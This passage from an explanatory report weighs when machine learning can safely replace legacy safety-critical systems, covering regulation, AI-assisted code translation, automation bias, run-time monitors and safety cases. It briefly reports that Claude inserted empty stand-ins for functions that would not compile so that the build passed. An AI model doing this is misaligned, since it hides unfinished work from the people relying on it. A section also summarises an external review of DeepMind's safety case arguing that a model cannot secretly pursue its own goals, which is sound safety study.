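EASA is also writing binding rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's draft guidance, which it put out for comment in June (EASA, 2026), goes further than the proposed rules and covers reinforcement learning and operations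 with no human user present.

EASA also addresses AI tools that help to build other systems, such as a model that translates old code. It holds that such a tool itself needs approval if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not if they independently check everything it produces.

The US FAA's July 2024 roadmap covers AI in aircraft. It explicitly excludes AI that makes the use of airspace more efficient, so it does not set out what evidence a model in the FAA's own control centres would need. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and suggested that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029, but it set no date for formal guidance on how to comply. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's repository, still calls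 for new AI-specific standards and better ways to handle a model's uncertainty.

Today, an agency that wanted to put a learned component in a function above level C would have to build its own argument and persuade its regulator case by case. These civil rules do not bind the military's nuclear systems.

### People and old code are opaque too

Supporters of machine learning object that these requirements hold a network to a standard that nothing else meets. Controllers and old programs keep aircraft apart every day, even though nobody can trace a decision through a controller's brain and an agency may have no one left who can follow its assembly code.

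The FAA qualifies controllers by training them, testing them and having them work live traffic beside an instructor who can take over. It doesn't require an explanation of how their brains reach decisions. If behaviour over a long trial is good enough evidence for a person, the objection is right that opacity alone can't disqualify a machine. But we also have other evidence about a person that we don't have about a machine.

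Decades of accident reports show that air traffic controllers tire, mishear call signs and see what they expect to see. Shifts, readbacks and rest rules exist because of those reports. A new controller will probably fail in the same ways, whereas a new model may fail in ways that nobody has catalogued. After a model makes a mistake, however, engineers can rerun the same version on the same inputs, and many identical copies can gain experience faster than any person could. Those advantages disappear if the vendor keeps changing the model.

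People can also be held accountable for what they do. An investigator can question a controller, and the FAA can retrain the controller or take away their certificate. The controller's answers may be mistaken or self-serving, but the controller has something to lose. Because a model doesn't, the FAA's roadmap makes its designer and maintainer accountable. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as a copilot or a colleague, because that blurs who is responsible. Holding the designer and maintainer accountable works only if the contract gives investigators access to the model, its training data and its logs.

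The strongest reply is that copies of a model make the same errors. Suppose a controller and a model each have a one in 1,000 chance of misjudging some rare situation. If two controllers judge it independently, both will be wrong one time in a million. Two copies of the model that receive the same data will both be wrong one time in 1,000, and so will twenty copies in twenty control centres. Buying the second model from another company may help less than expected, because the two models may have learned from much the same data. Even for separately written conventional programs, Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that failures are independent.

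Human controllers are not fully independent either, since they share training and look at the same screens, but they also use information from elsewhere. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning partly because he expected a first strike to involve many more than five missiles, and that expectation did not come from the satellite data.

Identical copies of a conventional program fail together as readily as identical networks do, as happened at NATS and on Ariane. The only advantage of old code here is that it is easier to correct afterwards, provided the agency still has the source code and someone who can read it.

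## Deciding where machine learning may sit in the system

How much evidence an agency needs before using a learned component depends on what happens when the component is wrong. Engineers may have days to correct a model's mistake in a maintenance report, but there may be only a minute to correct a bad instruction to an aircraft, and the pilot will probably follow it unless somebody intervenes. An agency can therefore accept a model in one position and sensibly refuse it in another.

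### Maintenance records

Safety depends least on a learned component when the component stays outside the running system and helps people maintain that system. The US Air Force is considering such a tool for Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. It has to keep 400 of these missiles ready to launch for longer than it planned because their replacement is years late. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the maintenance data sit in about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives, and staff spend many hours on tasks such as working out when parts may need replacing.

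In July 2026 the Air Force asked companies about an AI agent that would pull design drawings, maintenance data and other records into a single interface, after its earlier attempts to centralize the data had failed. The request, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, gives AI no role in launching missiles. A summary describes the request as market research, with no contract or funding implied.

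This is a good use of a model, because knowledge in scattered records is easily lost and a technician can check most answers against the original document. Omissions are harder to catch. If the tool misses one hard drive, a worn part may look sound, and nobody would have a reason to check it. The Air Force could reduce that risk by having the tool list which of the 60 systems it searched, and by keeping its fixed inspection dates whatever the tool reports. Gathering the data in one place also makes it easier for a spy to steal. The first phase covers sensitive but unclassified data, and the Air Force may later add data classified as secret.

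### Rewriting old code

AI can also read old code, write tests for it or translate it into a modern language. One large rewrite in 2026 shows how cheap translation has become. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, reports that about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. While one copy wrote, at least two others looked for faults in its work. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, so people are using it.

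GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious than Bun's. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team made the change in 128 steps, with human review, and kept shipping releases throughout. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. An agency responsible for a high-consequence system would do better to work in small steps, as GitHub did, than to change everything at once, as Bun did, because a fault that appears after a small change is easier to trace.

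Cost is therefore a much weaker reason to leave old code alone than it was. But Bun had a very thorough set of tests that did not depend on the programming language, which many old systems lack. On Linux alone, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Sumner's team has fixed them all. Bun's users could find such faults by running into them, but it would be unsafe to rely on that in a nuclear message network.

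The translation also kept at least one old fault. Bun's code for storing long filenames could write just past the end of a list. In the Rust version, a leftover temporary number cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered the fault. Rust then stopped the program, whereas the old version on Mac and Linux would have kept running and overwritten other data. Stopping is usually safer, but Ariane 5 was lost after its guidance units stopped because a number was too large.

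DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding work on the same problem through TRACTOR, a program that aims to automate the translation of C, the language of much of the older system software, into Rust. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct if it produces the same output as the original on every test input, which they say is not a proof of correctness. They want the same output even where the original relies on an error whose result the C standard leaves undefined, though their automatic scoring skips such cases for now.

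That definition is sensible when other systems depend on the old program's exact behaviour, but it means that a translator with a perfect score will also reproduce the old program's mistakes. For example, an exact Rust translation of Ariane 4's alignment routine would have kept its range limit and still destroyed Ariane 5.

### Checking the translation

Most systems that translate C into Rust come with an automatic check, and their developers report how often translations pass it. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 systems that use language models and re-tested the 11 that had released both the original C and their own Rust in usable form. He ran both versions on the same inputs and compared every output. All 11 had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary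 inputs. One translated function computed n² instead of n(2n − 1), so for n = 3 it returned 9 instead of 15.

The systems' own checks accepted 86 faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the fault. One system used a model checker, a program that tries to prove that two pieces of code agree for every input in a range. It recorded 90 passes, none of which had reached the step that compares the answers. In the 21 passes that covered faulty translations, the setup gave the two programs different inputs, 12 to the new one and 0 or 1 to the old one.

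Several of these systems date from 2024 and use older models, so Hassnain's results are better evidence about weak checks than about what models can do now. His count of defects is probably too low, because his own tests caught between 20% and 91% of the faults he planted, depending on the system. He also found two checks that worked well, which compared the programs fully and rejected every faulty translation their inputs exposed.

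An agency should therefore test its check before trusting it, by planting faults in a good translation and counting how many the check finds. Only one of the 34 systems had any reported test like this. Published scores also reveal little about rival tools. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) notes that TRACTOR's report on 150 test programs combines all the teams' results, so readers can't see which team failed which program.

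People also have to check that the tool did what they intended. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that would not compile, until he changed the instructions. One TRACTOR team's translation contained safe and unsafe versions of the same function, but the program called only the unsafe one.

Mathematical proof could give more assurance than tests, but a proof shows only that a program meets a specification. An old system may have no specification, or one that the program stopped matching decades ago. Engineers can use the old program as the specification and prove that the new one behaves identically, including any faults. A model can also write a specification from the old code, but that specification will describe what the code does instead of what it should do. If a message program discards the 257th message in a queue,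 the specification will list that as a rule. Only someone who knows the job can tell whether it is a fault or a deliberate limit. An agency whose experts are close to retirement should ask them such questions now, even if it won't translate any code for years.

### Advice to a person

A model that advises people has more influence over safety, because they act on its output while the system is running. The FAA's congestion forecaster, SMART, is one example. The safeguard is that people can reject bad advice, so an agency needs to know how often they do.

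Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which faulty identification by Patriot missile systems, and crews' habit of leaving them on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

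*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that occasionally failed to point out events they needed to respond to. They responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

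Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger study, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the suggestion as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

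People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate varied slightly with how much they knew about AI. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 correct answers in practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice.

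Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the public 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, in a similar ratio.) The cadets also paid more attention to how well the source had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

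The cadets may have been better at judging when to trust the AI because they were better at the task itself. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can do a task themselves need advice less and can more easily see when it is wrong. This explanation is simpler than the one Kahn and colleagues suggest, which is that military education and experience with AI improved the cadets' judgment. If the simpler explanation is right, an agency should worry most about controllers losing the skill that the model is helping with.

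Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but they still often do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

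A more accurate model can make its user worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people accept more wrong advice from an aid that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases and its user accepts 20% of the errors, one case in 500 goes wrong. If the developer then makes the model ten times more accurate, but the user relaxes and accepts 60% of the errors, about one case in 1,700 goes wrong, which is an improvement by a factor of only about three.

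An agency can measure how often its own staff accept wrong advice by planting some in a simulator. Thirty planted errors are too few, because by the rule of three a controller who rejects them all might still accept one in ten. The agency can also ask staff to record their own judgment before they see the model's, as Horowitz and Kahn did. People who see the advice first may defer to it more often than these experiments suggest.

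### Action under a simple monitor

Some tasks move too fast for a person to check every output. A model can then act by itself if a much simpler program watches it and can take over. Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version of this idea, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Sha set it out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It works like this:

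1. Engineers build a simple controller that they can analyse completely, even if it performs less well.
2. They calculate its recovery region, which is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.
3. A more complex controller, which could be a learned component, runs the system in normal use.
4. Before each command takes effect, a monitor predicts what condition the system will be in afterwards.
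5. If that condition is inside the recovery region, the command goes ahead. If it isn't, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a driverless train is 1,000 metres from a red signal and its brakes cut its speed by one metre per second every second. It can stop in time from any speed v for which v² is at most 2 × 1 × 1,000, or about 45 metres per second. A learned component can choose any lower speed, and the monitor can check that speed without any information about how the component chose it. If the monitor checks once a second, it needs a margin for the distance the train will cover before the next check.

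This design suits an opaque component because the safety argument doesn't depend on understanding it. Engineers have to show that the monitor, the switch, the simple controller and the calculated region are right, and all of these can be conventional. Sha cites the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary controller that used control laws from the older 747. An agency could likewise keep a well-understood legacy system as the fallback for a learned one. This wouldn't solve the problem of obsolescence, because the agency would still have to find spare parts and experts for the old system.

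Engineers now call the general approach run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard for it, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard adds an input manager, which Simplex left implicit, to check that incoming data are plausible before the monitor relies on them. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the usual standards for safety software, but the "complex function" they supervise need not. This could offer a way around the level C limit in the draft rules for machine learning in aviation, because the most demanding claims would rest on the conventional parts.

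The best evidence that such monitors work comes from one that supervises human pilots. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with software that constantly calculates whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. The software takes control only when the last chance to do so is about to pass. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had passed out.

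In air traffic control, a model might choose headings and speeds while a monitor projected every aircraft's path a few minutes ahead. The monitor would block any instruction that brought two aircraft within five nautical miles horizontally and a thousand feet vertically of each other. An engineer can read and test that rule. The monitor would also sometimes block safe instructions, and each time, somebody would have to take over traffic that a machine had arranged. If that happened too often, controllers would press for a looser limit.

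### Errors that get past both

A monitor can greatly reduce the number of undetected errors if its failures are independent of the model's. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, both fail together once in a million demands. But some situations may cause both to fail. If a radar reports an aircraft in the wrong place, for example, the model and the monitor will both use the wrong position.

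If a share s of the model's errors always defeats the monitor, the combined failure rate is 0.001 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.001). Even a small share makes a large difference:

| Share of the model's errors that also defeat the monitor | Both fail once in about |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 500,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |

With a 10% share, the monitor makes the system ten times safer instead of a thousand times. Improving the monitor's ordinary performance barely helps, because the rate would still be one in 10,000 even if it caught all the other errors.

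Showing that the monitor misses only a small share of the model's errors also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the share is below 1%, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 300 errors without missing any. If the model makes one error per 1,000 demands, that takes about 300,000 demands, which must resemble those the system will meet in service. Planting errors is quicker, but it tests the monitor only on errors the testers can think of.

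The fallback has to work too. If it fails one time in 100 when the monitor switches to it, that alone causes a failure once in 100,000 demands, ten times the one-in-a-million figure. Regular tests of the fallback may therefore improve safety more than a better monitor would.

A well-known experiment suggests that shared errors are common even when developers try to avoid them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students separately write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

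### The nuclear-plant precedent

A reactor's protection system typically has several identical channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down, but a common-cause failure can disable all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US power reactors, has long experience with this problem.

Something similar happened in February 1983 at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Two circuit breakers stuck when they should have opened automatically to shut the reactor down. Operators noticed and shut it down by hand within about half a minute. The manual switch worked because it also triggered a different mechanism inside the same breakers. The following year the NRC required plants to install separate and different equipment to limit the harm if a reactor failed to shut down.

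When plants began to replace analogue protection equipment with computers, the NRC applied the same reasoning to software. Under a policy it adopted in 1993, a plant's designers must assume that a common fault disables the digital system, then work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, they need a diverse backup, one unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup can do the job in another way and need not be of the same grade as the main system. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the safety computers.

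The NRC's guidance has allowed an exception for devices so simple that engineers can test every possible combination of inputs and internal states, which a large neural network could never be. A backup can also work very differently from the primary system. At Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, the primary protection system runs on software, while the secondary system uses magnetic logic and no software.

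Reactor owners have complained that the policy is costly and slow, and it probably helped keep ageing analogue equipment in American control rooms. The extra equipment can also activate when it shouldn't. In 2023 the NRC relaxed the policy somewhat, letting plants use a risk analysis to justify measures other than a diverse backup. The policy is still a good precedent for learned components, because it assumes that nobody can show the main system to be free of shared faults. Under such a rule, an agency would have to show how it would cope if every copy of its model failed at once. A second network from another company would not count as diverse until someone had shown that the two fail on different inputs.

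### When a monitor cannot work

A monitor needs a safe region that a simple program can check, such as one defined by the distance between two aircraft. A simple program can't check whether a written summary is fair, because the only way to find out whether a model has left out an important warning is to read the original reports, which is the work the model was meant to save. A second model could read them, but then both the task and the check would depend on learned components.

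The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A train can stop, but aircraft in flight can't, so the fallback in air traffic control has to keep directing them until they land. This limits how much an agency can gain from automation. Suppose controllers can safely handle 15 aircraft in a sector by themselves, and a learned system lets the sector take 40. If the system fails, the controllers have to take over all 40 at once. The recovery region therefore has to include a limit on traffic, and much of the promised extra capacity may be unusable.

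Finally, the fallback needs enough time to work. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots close the gap by 16 nautical miles a minute. If the monitor raises the alarm when they are 25 miles apart, they will reach the five-mile minimum separation in 75 seconds. Suppose a controller takes 30 seconds to understand the problem and 15 to give an instruction and hear it read back, and the aircraft take another 40 to turn far enough. That makes 85 seconds, so the monitor would have to raise the alarm when they were about 28 miles apart. Predictions become less certain further ahead, so a slower fallback also means more false alarms.

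If any of these conditions is missing, nothing reliably prevents the model's mistakes from causing harm. The agency must then rely on evidence about the model itself, and testing cannot provide enough evidence for functions whose failure could kill many people. The agency should use the model only for advice, if a person has the time and information to reject it, and otherwise keep the model out of the running system. Some warning and launch functions in nuclear command meet none of the three conditions.

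## Comparing the options in one safety case

An agency that keeps an old system can estimate the risk from its records, though that risk grows as the equipment wears out. Replacing the system may make the risk much smaller or much larger, and nobody will know which until the replacement has run for some time. To compare the options fairly, the agency has to assess both against the same safety claim over the same years and write down the doubts about each.

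### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "This flight-data system has less than a 5% chance of a severe failure before the end of 2030" rather than "the system is safe". Engineers then break the claim into smaller ones and explain why together they are enough. The smaller claims might be that the hardware will last, the software will cope with the expected traffic, staff can repair faults and outsiders can't get in. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as failure logs, load tests and inventories. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should start the case when development starts and keep revising it until the system is retired.

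The remaining part of the safety case is the doubts, which engineers have often considered without writing them down. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want engineers to search for doubts systematically and record each one with its answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting doubt is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log entry showing that the system froze last March. An undercutting doubt is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as a habit of restarting frozen screens without logging it.

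The control centre with 12 spare circuit boards, for example, would have to record the doubt that its stock may run out before the replacement arrives. Engineers can defeat this doubt by showing that a technician can repair enough of the failed boards, or by changing the system so that it needs fewer boards. Otherwise they must record it as a residual doubt, and someone with the authority to accept it must do so by name. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same treatment to a claim that an AI company's monitoring would detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day.

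Old systems often escape this scrutiny. The railway safety standard from IEC (2025), an international standards body, does not apply to existing systems that stay unmodified. Under a rule like that, engineers must justify replacing a circuit board but not keeping the old one for another ten years. The Ministry of Defence's *Journey to ALARP* (2019) sets a better rule, that nobody may operate British military equipment until someone has formally assessed and justified its risks. An agency with no safety case for its legacy system has not shown that keeping it is the cautious choice.

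### How a safety case goes wrong

A bad safety case can be worse than none. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type built in the 1960s. The manufacturers completed it in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave describes the findings of his official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturers spent four years on the Nimrod's safety case. Nobody who flew or serviced the aircraft at its home base contributed, and very few people there knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although its writers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that later destroyed a Nimrod.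 The inquiry's explanation, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. It is a particular danger with legacy systems, because people see a long record and conclude that they need not look for problems. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft often described the aircraft as it was designed and ignored its deterioration. He wanted shorter cases, written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that their writers would set out to manage risks instead of proving safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry rejected the new name. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases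 invaluable.

Some critics think the format itself encourages bias. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that many AI safety cases fall short of this, because developers write them at the end and argue mainly that tests found nothing wrong.

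Independent challenge is the most practical remedy, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. A team of six spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. They started by assuming the system was unsafe. Each member listed concerns alone before the group discussed them, so that nobody simply adopted a colleague's view. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

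DeepMind argued in part that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. An agency could have one team write the best argument that its old system will fail disastrously within five years, and another team write the best argument that the replacement will.

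Reviewers can still approve a document that the person in charge has never understood, and AI makes such documents easy to produce. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding. They would have to explain the case, reason from it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it, revise it, and list what they do not understand. The paper presents tests of these abilities, but nobody has taken them yet.

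### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. An agency needs a system for ten more years. A severe failure is one that stops the service nationwide for a day. The old system has 0.05 severe failures a year, or one in twenty years, and the rate rises by 10% a year as parts wear out. The expected number over ten years is

0.05 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) = 0.80.

The replacement contains a learned component. Its engineers see a 90% chance that it is sound and will have 0.01 severe failures a year. They see a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and will have 0.5 a year. The cutover adds a 20% chance of one more severe failure. The expected number is

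10 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.79.

The two totals are practically equal, but they come from different sources. Wear accounts for much of the old system's risk, and the agency can watch it increase. Of the replacement's 0.79, the possible hidden fault contributes 0.5, the cutover 0.2 and the sound version only 0.09. The agency would therefore gain much more by looking for hidden faults and rehearsing the cutover than by making the sound version even better.

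People may dispute the 10% chance of a hidden fault. If that chance is p, the replacement's total is 0.3 + 4.9p, which equals the old system's when p is about 10.1%. The replacement is clearly better if p is 5%, which gives a total of 0.55, and clearly worse if p is 20%, which gives 1.28. Nobody can estimate the chance of an undiscovered fault to within a percentage point, so the calculation can't settle the choice by itself.

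The old system's total is also uncertain. It is 0.63 if the failure rate rises by 5% a year and 1.02 if the rate rises by 15%. Barrett and colleagues use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is close enough to the truth for the decision it supports. Assuming steady growth of 10% would meet that standard if the options' totals were far apart, but here they are too close together.

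If the agency keeps the old system in working order and returns to it for good after the replacement's first severe failure in service, a hidden fault causes about one failure instead of five. The total falls from 0.79 to about 0.49, even counting the old system's own failures after the return. To get this benefit, the agency has to keep paying for spares and experts, and it can't dismantle the old system for parts.

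It would be better still if the old system could take over during a failure and prevent the harm, but it is hard to say how much better. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* finds that adding a second system of a different design seems to improve dependability, but does not make reliability easier to assess.

**If one failure is unrecoverable.** When the first failure would be a catastrophe, later ones hardly matter, and the agency should compare the chances of having any failure at all. For the old system, assuming that failures are independent, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.80), or 55%. The replacement gets through the ten years without a failure with probability

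0.8 × (0.9 × e^(−0.1) + 0.1 × e^(−5)) = 0.65,

so its chance of at least one is 35%. The replacement is now clearly ahead even though the expected numbers were equal. Most of its expected failures come from the one case in ten where it has a hidden fault, and in that case it would probably fail several times. Returning to the old system after the first failure no longer helps, because the harm is already done. Nor should anyone accept a 35% chance of a catastrophe, so the agency would have to look for a safer option than either.

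### What waiting is worth

The agency can also put off the decision and collect evidence. It runs the replacement beside the old system, without letting it affect the service, and records whether it would have failed. The agency switches to the replacement if it gets through the trial without a severe failure, and otherwise keeps the old system. The old system decays further during the wait, and the table includes the resulting failures.

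| Length of trial | Expected severe failures over ten years |
|---|---|
| No trial | 0.79 |
| 1 year | 0.63 |
| 2 years | 0.56 |
| 3 years | 0.55 |
| 4 years | 0.57 |
| 5 years | 0.61 |
| 7 years | 0.72 |

In this example, the best trial lasts three years. A replacement with a hidden fault has a 22% chance of running that long without failing, so a clean trial lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to 2.5%. After that, the agency learns less each year while the old system keeps getting worse. If the old system's failure rate rose by 30% a year instead of 10%, the best trial would last two years.

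Nearly all of the benefit comes from the evidence. If the agency waited three years without running a trial and then switched, the total would be 0.78, about the same as switching at once, and its remaining experts would have three fewer years to help with the change. An agency that proposes to wait should therefore have to say what it will measure, which result would make it switch and when it will decide, because otherwise it has in effect chosen to keep the old system.

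The table somewhat overstates the trial's value, because it assumes that every fault that would cause a failure in service also appears when the new system runs beside the old one. Some faults appear only when a system is in control. For example, if a model's instructions change how pilots fly, a trial in which no pilot receives them can't show the effect.

### When nobody trusts the numbers

Critics say that numerical safety cases give false precision, and they are right about a comparison of 0.79 with 0.80. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case declined to publish point estimates because the judgements involved were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They instead graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at the test tasks, but only weakly supported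 the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use.

Another way to avoid probabilities is to count the doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 7|10 means that engineers have resolved seven of ten recorded doubts. The count is easy to check, but it doesn't show how much the other three matter. An unresolved doubt can be serious, as the fire hazard was on the Nimrod.

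Words can also hide a disagreement that numbers would expose. Two officials may both call a hidden fault "unlikely" when one means a 5% chance and the other means 20%. In the invented example, those two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a middle way between the two. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then calculates with the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate and then update all of these probabilities with test results. Few people can defend beliefs that detailed.

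*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. At worst, the probability that both beliefs are true is only 89%. If either is false, the new system might fail on every demand. The worst-case failure probability is therefore about 0.11, so even these fairly strong beliefs support almost no claim about the new system.

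The worst-case figure drops to 0.005 after only ten test demands without a failure. A system that always fails would have failed the first test, so the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about one time in ten but happened to pass all ten. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the figure is about 0.001. Further tests barely lower it, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that. To go lower, the assessor needs reason to think that the old system might have no faults at all.

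Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as the starting belief about the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse, because a terrible system would soon fail its tests, whereas a slightly less bad one might pass them and still be unreliable. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to predict how likely software is to keep running without a failure.

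The same approach helps with the invented example because people don't have to agree on how bad a hidden fault would be. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the replacement has at most 0.01 severe failures a year and assumes nothing about the other 10%. After three years of trial without a severe failure, the worst-case average is 0.023 failures a year. Seven more years at that rate, plus the risk from the cutover, come to 0.36 failures, compared with 0.63 for keeping the old system.

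A sceptic who starts with 70% confidence gets a total of 0.59 for the replacement after the same trial, and so also narrowly favours it. Before the trial, a 30% chance of a hidden fault would have put that total at 1.77, more than twice the old system's. Three years of evidence can therefore lead two people to the same choice even if they disagree on the starting figure.

### Which rule decides

Regulators use several rules to decide whether the totals are acceptable, and each rule puts the burden of proof on a different party.

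British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 coal mine case, described in SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. The judge weighed the risk against the sacrifice, meaning the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An operator may refuse a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, the courts have not defined gross disproportion, but the ratio of sacrifice to risk that an operator must show rises with the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts savings, such as lower equipment costs, from the sacrifice.

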